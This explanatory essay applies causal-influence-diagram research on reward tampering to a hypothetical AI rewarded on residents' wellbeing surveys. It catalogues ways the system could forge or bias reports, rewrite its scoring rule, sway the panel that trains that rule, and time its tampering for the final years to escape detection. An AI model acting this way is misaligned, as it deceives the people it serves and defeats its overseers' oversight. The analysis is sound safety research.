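# Altering wellbeing reports or improving lives: what formal models of reward tampering say about an AI rewarded on reported wellbeing

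## An agent rewarded on wellbeing reports, drawn as a causal diagram

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task its designers intended. If the reward comes from people's reports of their own wellbeing, improving their lives will tend to raise it, but the system could also raise it by changing who gets the questionnaire, what mood they are in that day, or what they take a 7 out of 10 to mean. Researchers use causal influence diagrams, graphs that trace how an agent's decision can affect its reward, to work out which designs give an agent no reason to interfere.

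Some researchers already advocate training on such reports. In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that the companies behind large language models should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. The mode is meant for people who ask a chatbot about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the answer someone likes often differs from the answer that helps. Providers would ask consenting users days or weeks later whether the help had worked. They would use these follow-ups first for evaluation and, "where validated, as training signals". The paper proposes established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale only for evaluating whole studies. The most expensive training method it lists compares entire conversations and favors those that end in lower regret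 or greater clarity, which requires collecting outcomes over time.

Anderson and colleagues do not discuss a model that learns to shift the follow-up answers. They discuss reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure in ways that defeat its purpose, as a problem with the stand-ins that training uses now, such as engagement. They also address the objection that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, and agree that measurement is difficult. They come closest when they ask that training put explicit bounds on manipulation and keep separate targets for truthfulness, support and users' agency. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want human flourishing as a technical target, and they warn against systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize". Neither group proposes an agent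 that maximizes only one survey score, but that agent is still the one to analyze first because it isolates how a reward on reports affects an agent's incentives.

### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an *agent* takes *actions* in an environment and receives numerical *rewards*. It acts to maximize their expected sum. The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including everything that affects what happens next. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each thing the agent might have observed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the term "reinforcement learning" to any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal, so it covers more than robots and game players.

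Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of a support service for its residents. The system's actions are choosing whose damp flat gets repaired, who gets a visit from a debt adviser, and which letters go out when. Once a year the city asks a sample of residents how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the system receives the average answer as its reward. The state includes the condition of the flats, the residents' debts and health, and how their lives are going.

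Both the system and the program that computes the average have only partial information about how people's lives are going, which researchers call *partial observability*. The program calculates the reward from the recorded answers alone, which assumes that the answers bear a certain relation to the lives behind them. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two rewards. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. The *intended reward* encourages the task the designers had in mind. For the city, it is the number the system would receive if every step from lives to score worked as planned. A standard agent maximizes the observed reward.

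Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent learns while it acts in the same world that computes its reward. A company that gathers a batch of follow-ups, retrains its model and releases it again does something rather different. They expect many of their results to carry over to such training in some form, but leave the details to further work.

### The diagram

Causal influence diagrams combine influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1980s to lay out choices, with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable. A square marks a decision by the agent, and a diamond marks a utility. The agent maximizes the expected sum of its utilities. Circles, called chance nodes, mark all other variables. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. Everitt and colleagues use dotted arrows for those that lead into a decision.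 These *information links* show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can depend only on that information. The arrows cannot form a cycle.

The diagram gives only the structure of the problem. A full model also includes a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, which states how that node depends on the nodes that point to it. The agent chooses the decision. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about getting an AI system to report what it knows, still uses this definition in its analysis.

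For an agent whose reward comes from wellbeing reports, the diagram looks like this:

```
        ┌──→  W  ───┐
        │           ↓
   A ───┤           O ──→ R ←── Θ^R ←── D
        │           ↑
        └──→ Θ^O ───┘
```

| Variable | Node | Meaning | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | decision | what the agent does | the year's plan of repairs, visits and letters |
| W | chance | welfare: how well people's lives are in fact going | residents' lives, which nobody observes directly |
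| Θ^O | chance | reporting process: everything that turns lives into recorded answers | the sample, the timing, the wording, how residents use the scale, how the city stores answers |
| O | chance | wellbeing reports | the recorded answers from 0 to 10 |
| Θ^R | chance | scoring rule: the program that turns reports into a number | a plain average, or one that gives low answers extra weight |
| D | chance | feedback: judgements that train or correct the scoring rule | a panel's verdicts on which of two sets of results shows the better year |
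| R | utility | observed reward | the system's score |

The arrow from A to W represents the effect the city is paying for. For example, the system orders repairs to a damp flat, the tenant's child stops coughing, and the family's life improves. An arrow runs from W to O because people whose lives have improved tend to give higher answers, and another runs from O to R because the program computes the score from the answers. This chain, A → W → O → R, is the *welfare route*.

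The system's plan can also affect the survey. It might time the questionnaire for the week after the summer festival, send reminders only to tenants whose repairs are finished, or open the covering letter with a list of everything the city has done for the reader. These choices change the recorded answers but make a difference to hardly anyone's life. The diagram therefore has an arrow from A to Θ^O and another from Θ^O to O, which complete the *reporting route*, A → Θ^O → O → R.

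The two remaining arrows concern the program. The score depends on the scoring rule as well as the answers, so Θ^R points to R. If the city asks a panel to compare past results and fits the program's scoring rule to the panel's verdicts, D points to Θ^R.

Written as equations, the core of the diagram is

O = o(W, Θ^O)  and  R = r(O, Θ^R),

where o and r are whatever functions happen to hold in the world, leaving chance aside. Substituting one into the other gives R = r(o(W, Θ^O), Θ^R). Welfare enters the reward only inside the function o, side by side with the reporting process. No arrow runs from W straight to R, and a city that could draw one would not need a survey.

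The diagram adapts one that Everitt and colleagues draw for agents that can influence their own observations, replacing the task-relevant part of the state with welfare. It omits an information link into A, which would show that the system plans using last year's results. It also has no arrow from A to Θ^R or D, which assumes that the system can't influence the program or the panel. Without that assumption, the system could tamper with the scoring rule or the feedback as well as the reports.

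### When a variable is worth controlling

An agent has reason to control a variable only if doing so would be both useful and possible. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test. Fewer sick students would help, but nothing the lecturer decides affects who falls ill. Attendance also matters, and the lecturer can influence it by choosing whether to put the lecture online. The lecturer therefore has an incentive to control attendance but not illness.

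Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the idea into a definition. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy. Imagine that it had chosen some other action a, but let the change reach only the variable X, while everything else takes its normal course under the optimal policy. Write X_a for the value X would then have, and R(X_a) for the resulting reward. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

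E[R(X_a)] ≠ E[R],

where both expectations take into account what the agent knows when it decides. Control of X is then a means to reward, which is the sense of "instrumental".

In the city, suppose the plan with the highest expected score repairs fifty flats and leaves the survey alone. To test for an incentive on W, we keep the survey as it is and set welfare to what it would have been without the repairs. If the expected average drops, there is an incentive on W. To test for an incentive on Θ^O, we keep the benefit of the repairs and set the reporting process to what it would have been if the system had sent reminders only to satisfied tenants. If the expected average rises, there is an incentive on the reporting process, even though the best plan does not touch it. The system may have left the survey alone because biased reminders would have used up staff time that the repairs needed.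 An incentive in this sense is therefore a factor in the agent's choice, but it does not predict what the agent will choose.

These tests require numbers that designers rarely have, but the main result of *Agent Incentives* requires only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. This means that at least one way of filling in the functions and probabilities would produce the incentive. If there is no path from the decision to X, the agent's choice cannot affect X, and if there is no path from X to the reward, changing X cannot affect the reward. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. For any diagram that does have a path from the decision through X to a utility node, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct functions under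 which the expectations differ. Therefore, no test based on the graph alone could rule out more incentives than this one does. The restriction to one decision matters little here, because that decision can be the choice of an entire policy, such as the city's plan for the year.

Welfare passes the test because it lies on the path A → W → O → R, and the reporting process passes because it lies on the path A → Θ^O → O → R. The scoring rule and the feedback fail because no arrow from A reaches them. The diagram therefore rules out an incentive to change either one, as long as its assumptions hold.

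The same paper has an example with a similar structure, a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to find posts that suit each user. But the posts also affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram allows for an incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might get more clicks by stirring strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

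When the survey is repeated every year, the agent's incentives extend to future years. *MONA* (2025), which presents a training method against multi-step reward hacking, uses the path criterion to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and every reward from its current action onward. A letter that the city's system sends this spring can raise the system's reward from a survey four years from now, either because a resident got out of debt or because residents have come to use the scale differently.

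### When the only motive is better information

Some variables affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system cannot observe how active the user is, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would serve the system's objective, but only because a more accurate count leads to a better recommendation. Physical activity, by contrast, affects fitness whatever the system recommends, so the incentive there is direct control.

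Everitt and colleagues give a general rule in their work on reward tampering. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, the city's system might read a log of residents' complaints that nobody scores. It could gain by getting people to describe their problems more exactly, but not by making the log look rosier, because it would then send repair crews to the wrong flats.

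This protection would disappear if the calorie system were rewarded for the step count itself. A path would then run from the firmware to the reward without passing through any recommendation, and firmware that counts phantom steps would earn as much reward as a longer walk. The annual survey is like the step count in this case, because the agent is rewarded for the answers themselves. If the agent also uses those answers to plan, it has a competing reason to keep them accurate, since inflated answers are poor guides to action. Everitt and colleagues point out that this check on tampering disappears once the agent and the scoring program use different observations. By this reasoning, a city that gave its system a separate and better source of data on residents' lives would remove one of the system's reasons to keep the survey accurate.

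### What the graph cannot settle

Everitt and colleagues insist that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. A cautious analyst might keep the arrow from A to Θ^O even if an independent statistics office ran the survey, drew the sample at random and kept the date secret, though A might then have no effect on Θ^O. If every resident already answered 10, no plan could raise the reward by either route. The analysis also doesn't establish how clever a system must be before an incentive affects its behavior. Everitt and colleagues think that incentives will matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but they leave open whether that takes advanced causal reasoning.

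An agent with no instrumental control incentive over how people answer surveys can still change how they answer as a side effect. The concept covers only influence that serves as a means to reward. *Agent Incentives* points out that every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction even though the reward does not depend on that variable.

The graph also cannot rank incentives. W and Θ^O pass the same test in the same way, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. Predicting which route an agent takes requires numbers for how much a given effort along each route would raise the reported score.

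The method also assumes the causal structure, so a conclusion that some incentive is absent is only as strong as the case for each missing arrow. With wellbeing reports, the arrow to worry about runs from A to Θ^O. Leaving it out means claiming that nothing the system does affects how people answer at a given level of welfare. A statistics office with tight control of its survey might defend that claim for the city. The claim is much harder to defend for the mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, in which the model may talk for weeks with the person who later fills in the follow-up. Their bounds on manipulation would make the reporting route harder to use but would not remove it. A model could lower a user's reported regret by helping them make a better decision, or by leading them to judge the same decision more kindly. It is not obvious whether the second change belongs to W or to Θ^O.

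## Which interventions count as tampering with a wellbeing measure

When a chatbot softens a user's regret, its designers have to decide whether it has helped the user or tampered with its own reward. Everitt and colleagues' definitions for sorting such cases are easy to apply to forged data and rewritten programs, but when a system influences people's attitudes, the classification depends on what the designers think wellbeing is.

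### Two kinds of tampering, or three

In the 2019 version of their work, Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the source code of the scoring rule, which is *reward-function tampering*. It can influence the judgements that train the scoring rule, which is *feedback tampering*. Or it can leave the scoring rule alone and feed it false information about the world, which is *observation tampering* (also called reward-function-input tampering). The 2021 version has only two kinds. It places feedback tampering under reward-function tampering, because both leave the agent with a scoring rule that its designers did not want. This fits the city's diagram, where feedback affects the reward only through the scoring rule. The separate name is still useful, since corrupted judgements and a corrupted program need different remedies.

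The 2021 version also defines improper influence on the scoring rule. Designers expect the rule in use to match the one they intend, at least after some corrections, if certain conditions hold. Typically, these require that the agent not interfere with the rule's program or the feedback used to train it. An agent tampers with the scoring rule if it influences the rule by causing one of these conditions to fail.

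Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid game in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a rule that rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the rule. The conditions forbid the agent to step on the tiles that set the rule or to walk around the user, so dodging a correction also counts as tampering. The city's system would be tampering in the same way if it scheduled the panel's meeting for a week when the strictest members were away. If the panel saw honest results and decided to give low answers more weight, that change would not be tampering.

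In observation tampering, the program stays as its designers wrote it and correctly computes a score from misleading input. In one real example from the 2019 version, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that a human judge would think it had grasped it.

The same person can supply both the input (O) and the feedback (D) in a wellbeing survey. A resident's answers to the annual questionnaire are part of O. If she also sits on the panel that compares past results, her verdicts are part of D. Flattering her before she fills in the questionnaire might distort one answer, but flattering her before the panel meets could change how the program scores everyone's answers from then on.

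### Gaming an honest survey

An agent can also collect reward for the wrong behavior without interfering with the reward process. Everitt and colleagues call this *gaming*. One of their examples is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. An agent was supposed to win the race, but it found a way to earn more reward without changing how the game kept score. It went around in a small circle, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats.

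The city's system could do something similar if it got hold of the list of residents in this year's sample and repaired only their flats. Their lives would improve, they would answer truthfully, and the program would average their answers correctly. But the city would still get a false picture of everyone outside the sample.

Honest answers can also mislead by leaving out things that matter. Kimball (2019), in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, applies the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If people's life-satisfaction answers give too little weight to the future or to people in other countries, even a well-intentioned government that maximizes the average answer may spend too little on education and foreign aid. With a limited budget, a government seeking higher scores will favor whatever raises life satisfaction over the other things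 people value.

Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later call observation tampering "a specific variety of gaming" because it exploits a scoring rule that cannot detect false input. For a designer, it is more useful to ask whether the agent changed how people's answers relate to their lives. Forging answers changes that relation, but working from a leaked sample list does not. The distinction matters in practice because, according to the 2019 version of the paper, its remedy for observation tampering does not help against other forms of gaming.

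### Sorting interventions by the arrow they act on

| What the city's system does | Where it acts | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces stored answers with higher ones | Θ^O → O | observation tampering |
| Sends reminders only to contented residents | Θ^O → O | observation tampering |
| Rewords the question, or moves questions about the city's problems to the end | Θ^O → O | observation tampering |
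| Tells respondents that 8 is the usual answer for someone in good health | Θ^O → O | observation tampering |
| Hints that people who give low scores will lose their place in the repair queue | Θ^O → O, while W falls | observation tampering |
| Rewrites the program so that it ignores answers below 4 | Θ^R → R | reward-function tampering |
| Wins over panel members before they compare results | D → Θ^R | feedback tampering (reward-function tampering in the 2021 version) |
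| Repairs only the flats of residents on a leaked sample list | W → O | gaming |

The threat about the repair queue lowers residents' answers through the welfare route, by making their lives worse, but raises them more through the reporting route. How we classify some other interventions depends on how the city organizes its data. For example, deleting low answers as outliers is tampering with the observations if the system does it before the program runs, but tampering with the scoring rule if the system builds the deletion into the program.

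The economists Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, imagine a government in a similar position, whose re-election depends on a national happiness index. They sort its options by political legitimacy. Reducing unemployment is desirable, inventing answers from happy citizens is illegitimate, and many reactions in between are "dubious". These dubious reactions act on different parts of the causal diagram. Adopting a new index that happens to look better replaces the scoring rule. Holding the survey on Valentine's Day, leaving prisoners out of the population and counting visitors in, or following up only with non-respondents who are probably content all act on the reporting process. Inventing answers acts on the reporting process too, so the diagram doesn't show how serious an offense is.

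Selecting who answers would be easy on a large scale, because most people who receive these surveys ignore them. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a review of how economists use wellbeing surveys, lists a response rate of 17 percent for the official British survey in early 2023. A system that decides who gets a follow-up letter could greatly influence who ends up in such a sample.

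In the companion paper *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) conclude that nobody can trust a happiness index once a government has made it the goal of policy. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, Stutzer (2019) rejects maximizing a wellbeing index partly for the same reason. Frey and Gallus's evidence comes from other statistics. Governments have left the long-term unemployed out of unemployment figures, and Argentina reported inflation of 9.7 percent when outside estimates put it close to 24 percent. Frey and Gallus admit that little research exists on how common such manipulation is. They expect happiness data to be especially vulnerable, because nobody can check a subjective answer against an independent record.

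### What "intended range" leaves open

In the 2021 version, the input to a scoring rule has an assumed relation to the "task-relevant features" of the world. An agent commits observation tampering if it changes this relation beyond its intended range of variation. Everitt and colleagues define the relation, somewhat loosely, by the effect that changing one of those features would have on the later input. In the survey, if a resident's life improved by a fixed amount in an ordinary year, her recorded answer might rise from 5 to 7. If the system has frightened her into answering 9 whatever happens, the same improvement will not raise her answer at all, so the relation has changed.

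The restriction to task-relevant features is essential because a camera shows whatever is in front of the lens, even a picture that an agent has put there. The picture changes how the camera's image relates to the things that matter for the task, but not how it relates to the full state of the world. Likewise, a resident's answer always depends on her state of mind, including a good mood caused by a letter from the city. The letter counts as interference only if the designers have separated her welfare from everything else that shapes her answer. The 2019 version acknowledges that there may be "no clear boundary" between the part of the world that determines the observations and the rest of the world.

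Frey and Gallus argue that chance influences on people's answers, such as the weather, cancel out when researchers average many answers. But the weather's influence doesn't cancel out if somebody chooses the survey date for its weather. Suppose the city permits the survey at any time from March to October, and its system picks the sunniest week of June every year. Each survey falls on a date that the city intended to allow. The city can call this tampering only if its intention covered how the system chooses the date as well as which dates are acceptable. The graph doesn't distinguish these two cases, because it has the same arrow from A to Θ^O in both.

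The scoring rule is easier to check than how residents answer because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, anyone can query a program with any input. The city could run its averaging program on a thousand invented sets of answers and compare the results with what it wanted, but it can't replay a resident's life under different conditions to see how she would answer in each.

### How people answer when nobody interferes

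A designer might define the intended range as the way people answer when nobody is trying to influence them. But people may misreport their feelings even then. In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) tried to measure how far reports differ from feelings by asking participants on the online research platform Prolific about both. People in a relationship imagined that it ended within the next week. They rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would feel on a typical day two months later. They also gave the number they would report if a survey asked them then. Other participants considered the death of a loved one, a promotion or, if out of work, landing a dream job. People who had been through a breakup, a death or a promotion in the previous six months answered the same two questions about the past. The researchers randomized the order of the questions.

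The 466 people who imagined a breakup expected, on average, to report 0.57 points more happiness than they would feel, over a third of a standard deviation of the reported scores. Forty-nine percent expected to overstate their happiness and 13 percent to understate it. The average gap was 0.49 points among the 240 people who imagined a bereavement, and about zero for promotions and dream jobs. Among the 90 people who looked back on a real breakup, the average gap was 0.61 points, close to the figure for imagined breakups. Only 60 people looked back on a real bereavement, and their average gap was not statistically significant.

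People asked both questions might give different numbers because of the contrast between them. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also compared only the first answers, from one group asked about feelings and another asked about reports. For imagined breakups, the gap was 0.73, so the contrast does not explain it. For recalled breakups, the gap was 0.24, and the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero.

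The method also assumes that people can predict their own misreporting. The researchers tested this with a task in which they knew the true average. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times and paid them ten cents for every head they reported. The average report was 5.59 heads, whereas honest reports would average about 5. Another 212 people read the instructions and said what they would report, and their average was 5.57. The two averages nearly match, but people who overreport heads for money know that they are doing it. The test provides weaker support for the method when people distort their answers out of pride or without noticing.

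If the results hold for ordinary surveys, people hide part of the effect of some misfortunes. The city's system would then receive too little reward for preventing them, because people's answers would fall less than their feelings. The results also make the intended range harder to set. If the city requires answers to match feelings exactly, its survey may be out of range before the system has done anything. If it accepts ordinary habits of answering, a system could increase a half-point exaggeration to a full point by sending residents letters praising how well they cope. The city would have to decide how much added exaggeration is too much.

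These habits may also change once the survey has consequences. Frey and Gallus expect left-wing voters under a right-wing government to understate their happiness and the government's supporters to overstate theirs, but they cannot predict which effect would be larger overall. In the city, residents who learn that low scores bring repairs might start giving low scores, so a range based on surveys from before the system took over could soon be out of date.

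### Four hard cases

Benjamin and colleagues note that judging the quality of a person's life requires "some philosophical view of what makes life good". Four such views are common. On a *hedonist* account, welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On a *life-satisfaction* account, it is how favorably people judge their own lives. On a *desire* account, it is how far people get what they want, though many versions count only what they would want if well informed. On an *objective-list* account, things such as health, knowledge and friendship make a person's life better even if the person doesn't enjoy or want them.

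Suppose the city's system can give residents a euphoric drug, offer therapy that changes their outlook, persuade them to expect less from life, or send them false good news. All four could raise the answers to the same survey question, but whether each does so by improving lives or by altering reports depends on the account of wellbeing.

| Case | Hedonist | Life satisfaction | Desire | Objective list |
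|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphoric drug | W, while the pleasure lasts | W, if residents judge their lives better | Θ^O, unless they want the drug | Θ^O, and W falls if it harms their health |
| Therapy that changes outlook | W, if they feel better | W | W, as far as it gives them what they want | W, as far as it improves health or relationships |
| Lowered expectations | W, if they feel less frustrated | W, if they judge their lives differently; Θ^O, if they only use the numbers differently | Θ^O, if they would still want more when well informed | Θ^O |
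| False good news | W, until they learn the truth | W, unless the judgement has to be informed | Θ^O | Θ^O, and W falls if false beliefs are bad in themselves |

A hedonist might not count the drug as tampering, even though it looks like an obvious case. Everitt and colleagues suggest that hedonic drugs can be seen as directly increasing a person's reward, much as rats in a famous experiment pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centers. In those examples the agent itself gets the pleasure, whereas in the city the agent is the support system and the pleasure goes to the residents it is supposed to help. On a hedonist account, that pleasure is part of the intended result. Frey and Gallus discuss a government that hands out a happiness pill, and note that plenty of people already take alcohol, coffee or Ritalin to feel better. A hedonist can still object to the timing. If the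 system hands out the drug in survey week and residents then answer as though the whole year had gone well, most of the rise in reported wellbeing comes from the reporting process. A hedonist would find it much harder to reject a dose that worked safely all year.

Therapy can improve welfare on all four accounts, but like coaching before a survey, it also changes how people look at their lives. Suppose a resident in therapy stops treating every setback as proof that she has failed. She sleeps better, sees her friends more often and raises her rating from 4 to 8. On an objective-list account, perhaps two of those four points reflect better health and friendships, and the other two reflect her rating the same circumstances more generously. A single intervention can therefore work through both W and Θ^O, and designers who want to reward only the improvement would have to separate the two effects.

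When a system raises wellbeing reports by lowering expectations, designers also need to know why people's answers changed. Suppose the system keeps telling tenants that damp walls are normal and that repairs take ten years, and their answers rise from 5 to 7. They may feel better about their lives, or they may have changed what they mean by a 7. Benjamin and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in a classic finding about lottery winners, whose reported happiness had returned to the level of a control group a year after the win. The winners may have become used to their money, or they may have begun to use the scale differently. People's habits in using scales can extend across very different questions. In one study, people's ratings of how dark a circle looked were correlated with their answers about wellbeing.

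Researchers can sometimes tell whether people's ratings differ because they see their situation differently or because they use the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues report a study in which patients with a certain disease rated quality of life with it higher than healthy people did. The two groups rated other diseases similarly, which suggests that the patients had a different view of their own disease but used the scale as everyone else did. The city could likewise ask tenants to rate hardships that the system's letters never mention. If only their ratings of damp flats had risen, the letters would have changed their view of damp. The city would still have to decide whether people who mind damp less are better off in a damp flat. Another common method compares people's past answers with how they now rate the same period. It has produced mixed results and usually assumes that they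 remember the period accurately.

Accounts of wellbeing disagree most sharply about false good news. Suppose the system sends a tenant a letter promising that the city will rebuild her block next year, when the city has no such plan. On a hedonist account, her real relief improves her life until she finds out. On a desire account, she has gained nothing, because she wanted a new home, not the belief that she would get one. She answers the survey honestly, but her answer rises because the system misled her, and the error enters the score.

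### When a satisfied resident is better off by definition

On a pure life-satisfaction account, welfare consists only of people's judgements of their own lives, so the false letter is an improvement. Anything that makes those judgements more favorable increases welfare, whether it is a repaired roof, a lie or years of propaganda. An agent that aimed to increase welfare in this sense would have no reason to prefer repairing the roof unless the repair improved people's judgements more or cost less.

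Even on this account, a person's judgement about their life differs from the answer they record, although Benjamin and colleagues point out that people use "life satisfaction" for both the survey answer and what the survey is trying to measure. A frightened resident who writes down 9 but privately thinks 3 has not become more satisfied. Forgery, biased sampling and intimidation therefore remain tampering on every account. On this one, only interventions that really change what people think of their lives become improvements by definition.

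A defender can also require that satisfaction last. If welfare is a person's satisfaction over a whole year or a whole life, a boost timed for the survey adds very little to it. This resolves the case of the letter if the truth comes out in January, but not cases where the system keeps the tenant deceived or where expectations never recover.

Another reply is to count only judgements that are informed and free from manipulation. This rules out the false letter, because it misinforms the tenant, but still allows therapy that she chose knowing what it involved. The reply is plausible, but it loses the simplicity that made the pure account attractive. Few people know everything relevant about their own lives, so the designers have to choose which mistakes disqualify a judgement. They also have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, which is much the same decision that the intended range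 required. And they cannot tell from an ordinary survey whether an answer of 8 is based on good information.

A committed defender could accept the result and deny that anyone else is entitled to overrule a contented tenant. But if people's preferences matter to their welfare, their choices count against this view, because people do not always choose what they expect to satisfy them most. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study of medical students ranking the hospital training posts they wanted, a decision they think over for months with plenty of advice. The students' rankings differed from the order in which they expected the posts to make them happy or satisfied. Prestige and their partners' wishes counted for more in the rankings than in the predictions. A broader survey question might reduce the discrepancy, but the familiar questions leave out things that people will give up some satisfaction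 to get.

Designers who want to classify the letter about the rebuilt block as tampering therefore have to reject the pure account or add conditions to it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from tampering. Their methods aim to stop an agent from corrupting the reward process and leave open how to specify a good reward.

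## Why a standard reward maximizer may prefer the reports to the lives

Even if the city has decided what it means by a good life and knows which interventions count as tampering, its support system still maximizes the number it receives. Whether the system repairs flats or tampers with the questionnaire depends on how much each would add to that number, which the causal diagram cannot show. The case below uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning.

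Residents' welfare and their reports both average 6 out of 10. (Nobody observes welfare, so putting it on the same scale is only a convenience.) The system can afford one of four projects, which all cost the same.

| Project | Mean welfare (W) | Mean report (O) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve lives | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Alter the reporting | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3. Rewrite the scoring rule | 6 | 6 | 10 |
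| 4. Win over those who train the rule | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The system can raise its reward in four ways. It can improve lives by repairing flats and sending out debt advisers, and residents then honestly report the difference. It can alter the reporting by forging answers, pressuring residents or choosing who responds, so that a 10 is recorded for everyone. It can rewrite the program to return 10 whatever residents answer. It can also win over the panel, whose verdicts then train a rule that scores an average answer of 6 as a 10. Rewriting the program requires an arrow from A to Θ^R, and winning over the panel requires one from A to D. The diagram of the survey left out both arrows.

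A standard agent values each project at the reward it expects, which is 7 for improving lives and 10 for each of the other three. If the reward process worked as the city intended, improving lives would still earn 7, but the others would earn only 6 each. The agent therefore turns down the only project that helps anyone, and it has no preference among the rest.

Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in their grid game. When the agent can change the scoring rule, its best plan is to make rocks as well as diamonds earn points and then collect both. When it can change its observations, it covers its whole field of view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

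### When altering the reports pays

The case is generous to tampering, which always succeeds and costs no more than honest work. Suppose instead that the city discovers altered reports with probability p and then sets the reward to 0. Altering the reports is now worth 10(1 − p) on average, and improving lives is still worth 7. Tampering wins when

10(1 − p) > 7, or p < 0.3.

The system would therefore alter the reports even if it expected the city to catch it one time in four.

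More generally, let w be the score from honest work, m the score from undetected tampering and d the score after discovery. Tampering has the higher expected score when p < (m − w)/(m − d). If the city only corrects the data after discovery and assigns the true score of 6, the threshold rises to 0.75, because discovered tampering scores only one point less than honest work. If the city assigns −10 instead, the threshold falls to 0.15.

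The p in this formula is the agent's own estimate, so designers could also try to change what the agent believes. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent that considers a large negative reward possible, although its real environment gives rewards only between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, such an agent becomes averse to novel schemes. If the city's system thought that discovery might bring a reward of −90, a 3 percent chance of that would be enough to deter tampering. The same caution could also deter the system from trying new and better ways of helping people.

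Better honest options also lower the threshold. If the system could bring lives to 9 for the same money, tampering would earn more reward only if p were below 0.1. If it could bring them to 10, tampering would earn less if there were any risk of discovery and the same if there were none. This depends on the scale having a maximum. If the city based the reward on the number of thank-you messages it received, the system could always fake more than it could earn.

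A fixed deduction from reward discourages tampering in the short run. If altering the reports takes one point off the reward, the threshold drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and at three points or more tampering never earns more than honest work within a single year. But the deduction may apply only once. Suppose breaking into the survey database loses the system 12 points and lets it record a 10 every year afterwards, with no risk of discovery. Its total is then −2 after one year, compared with 7 for honest work, but 38 after five years, compared with 35. The size of the city also matters, because repairs cost more when there are more flats, whereas changing a line in the program that stores the answers costs about the same for a thousand residents as for a million.

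Lives often improve slowly, which favors tampering. Suppose repairs and debt advice raise the average answer from 6 to 7 by a quarter of a point each year, while altering the reports raises it to 10 at once. Suppose also that the city either discovers the scheme at the outset, with probability p, and gives no reward in any year, or never discovers it. An agent that counts only the first year expects 6.25 from improving lives and 10(1 − p) from tampering, so it tampers when p is below 0.375. Over four years the threshold is about 0.34, and over ten years about 0.32. Counting more years lowers the threshold further, but in this version never below 0.3.

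The result is different if each year of tampering risks discovery and discovery ends the system's rewards for good. Suppose a year of honest work always earns 7, as in the earlier case, and the annual risk is 10 percent. A year of tampering now earns 9 on average, 2 more than honest work, but reduces the system's expected later earnings by a tenth. The system therefore tampers only when it expects to earn less than 20 points in later years. Under a ten-year contract, it expects 9 points from the final year, 17.1 from the last two and 24.4 from the last three. Its best plan is therefore to work honestly for seven years and tamper for the last three, so a city that watched only the first seven years would see nothing wrong.

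### How far a questionnaire can move an average

In the invented case, altered reporting raises the average by four points, while better lives raise it by only one. A real survey allows a similar comparison. Starting in January 2008, Gallup telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen American adults every day and asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). For the first year, interviewers asked about politics immediately before the ladder question. Angus Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, used the data to study the recession and found that the largest movements in the data came from the questionnaire.

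In early January 2009, Gallup randomly divided its respondents so that half still heard the political questions first and half heard none. Those who heard them placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower on the ladder. On 6 April, Gallup inserted a question about satisfaction with one's personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1. The average in the uncorrected data jumped that day. Deaton estimates that income per head would otherwise have had to more than double to produce the same increase.

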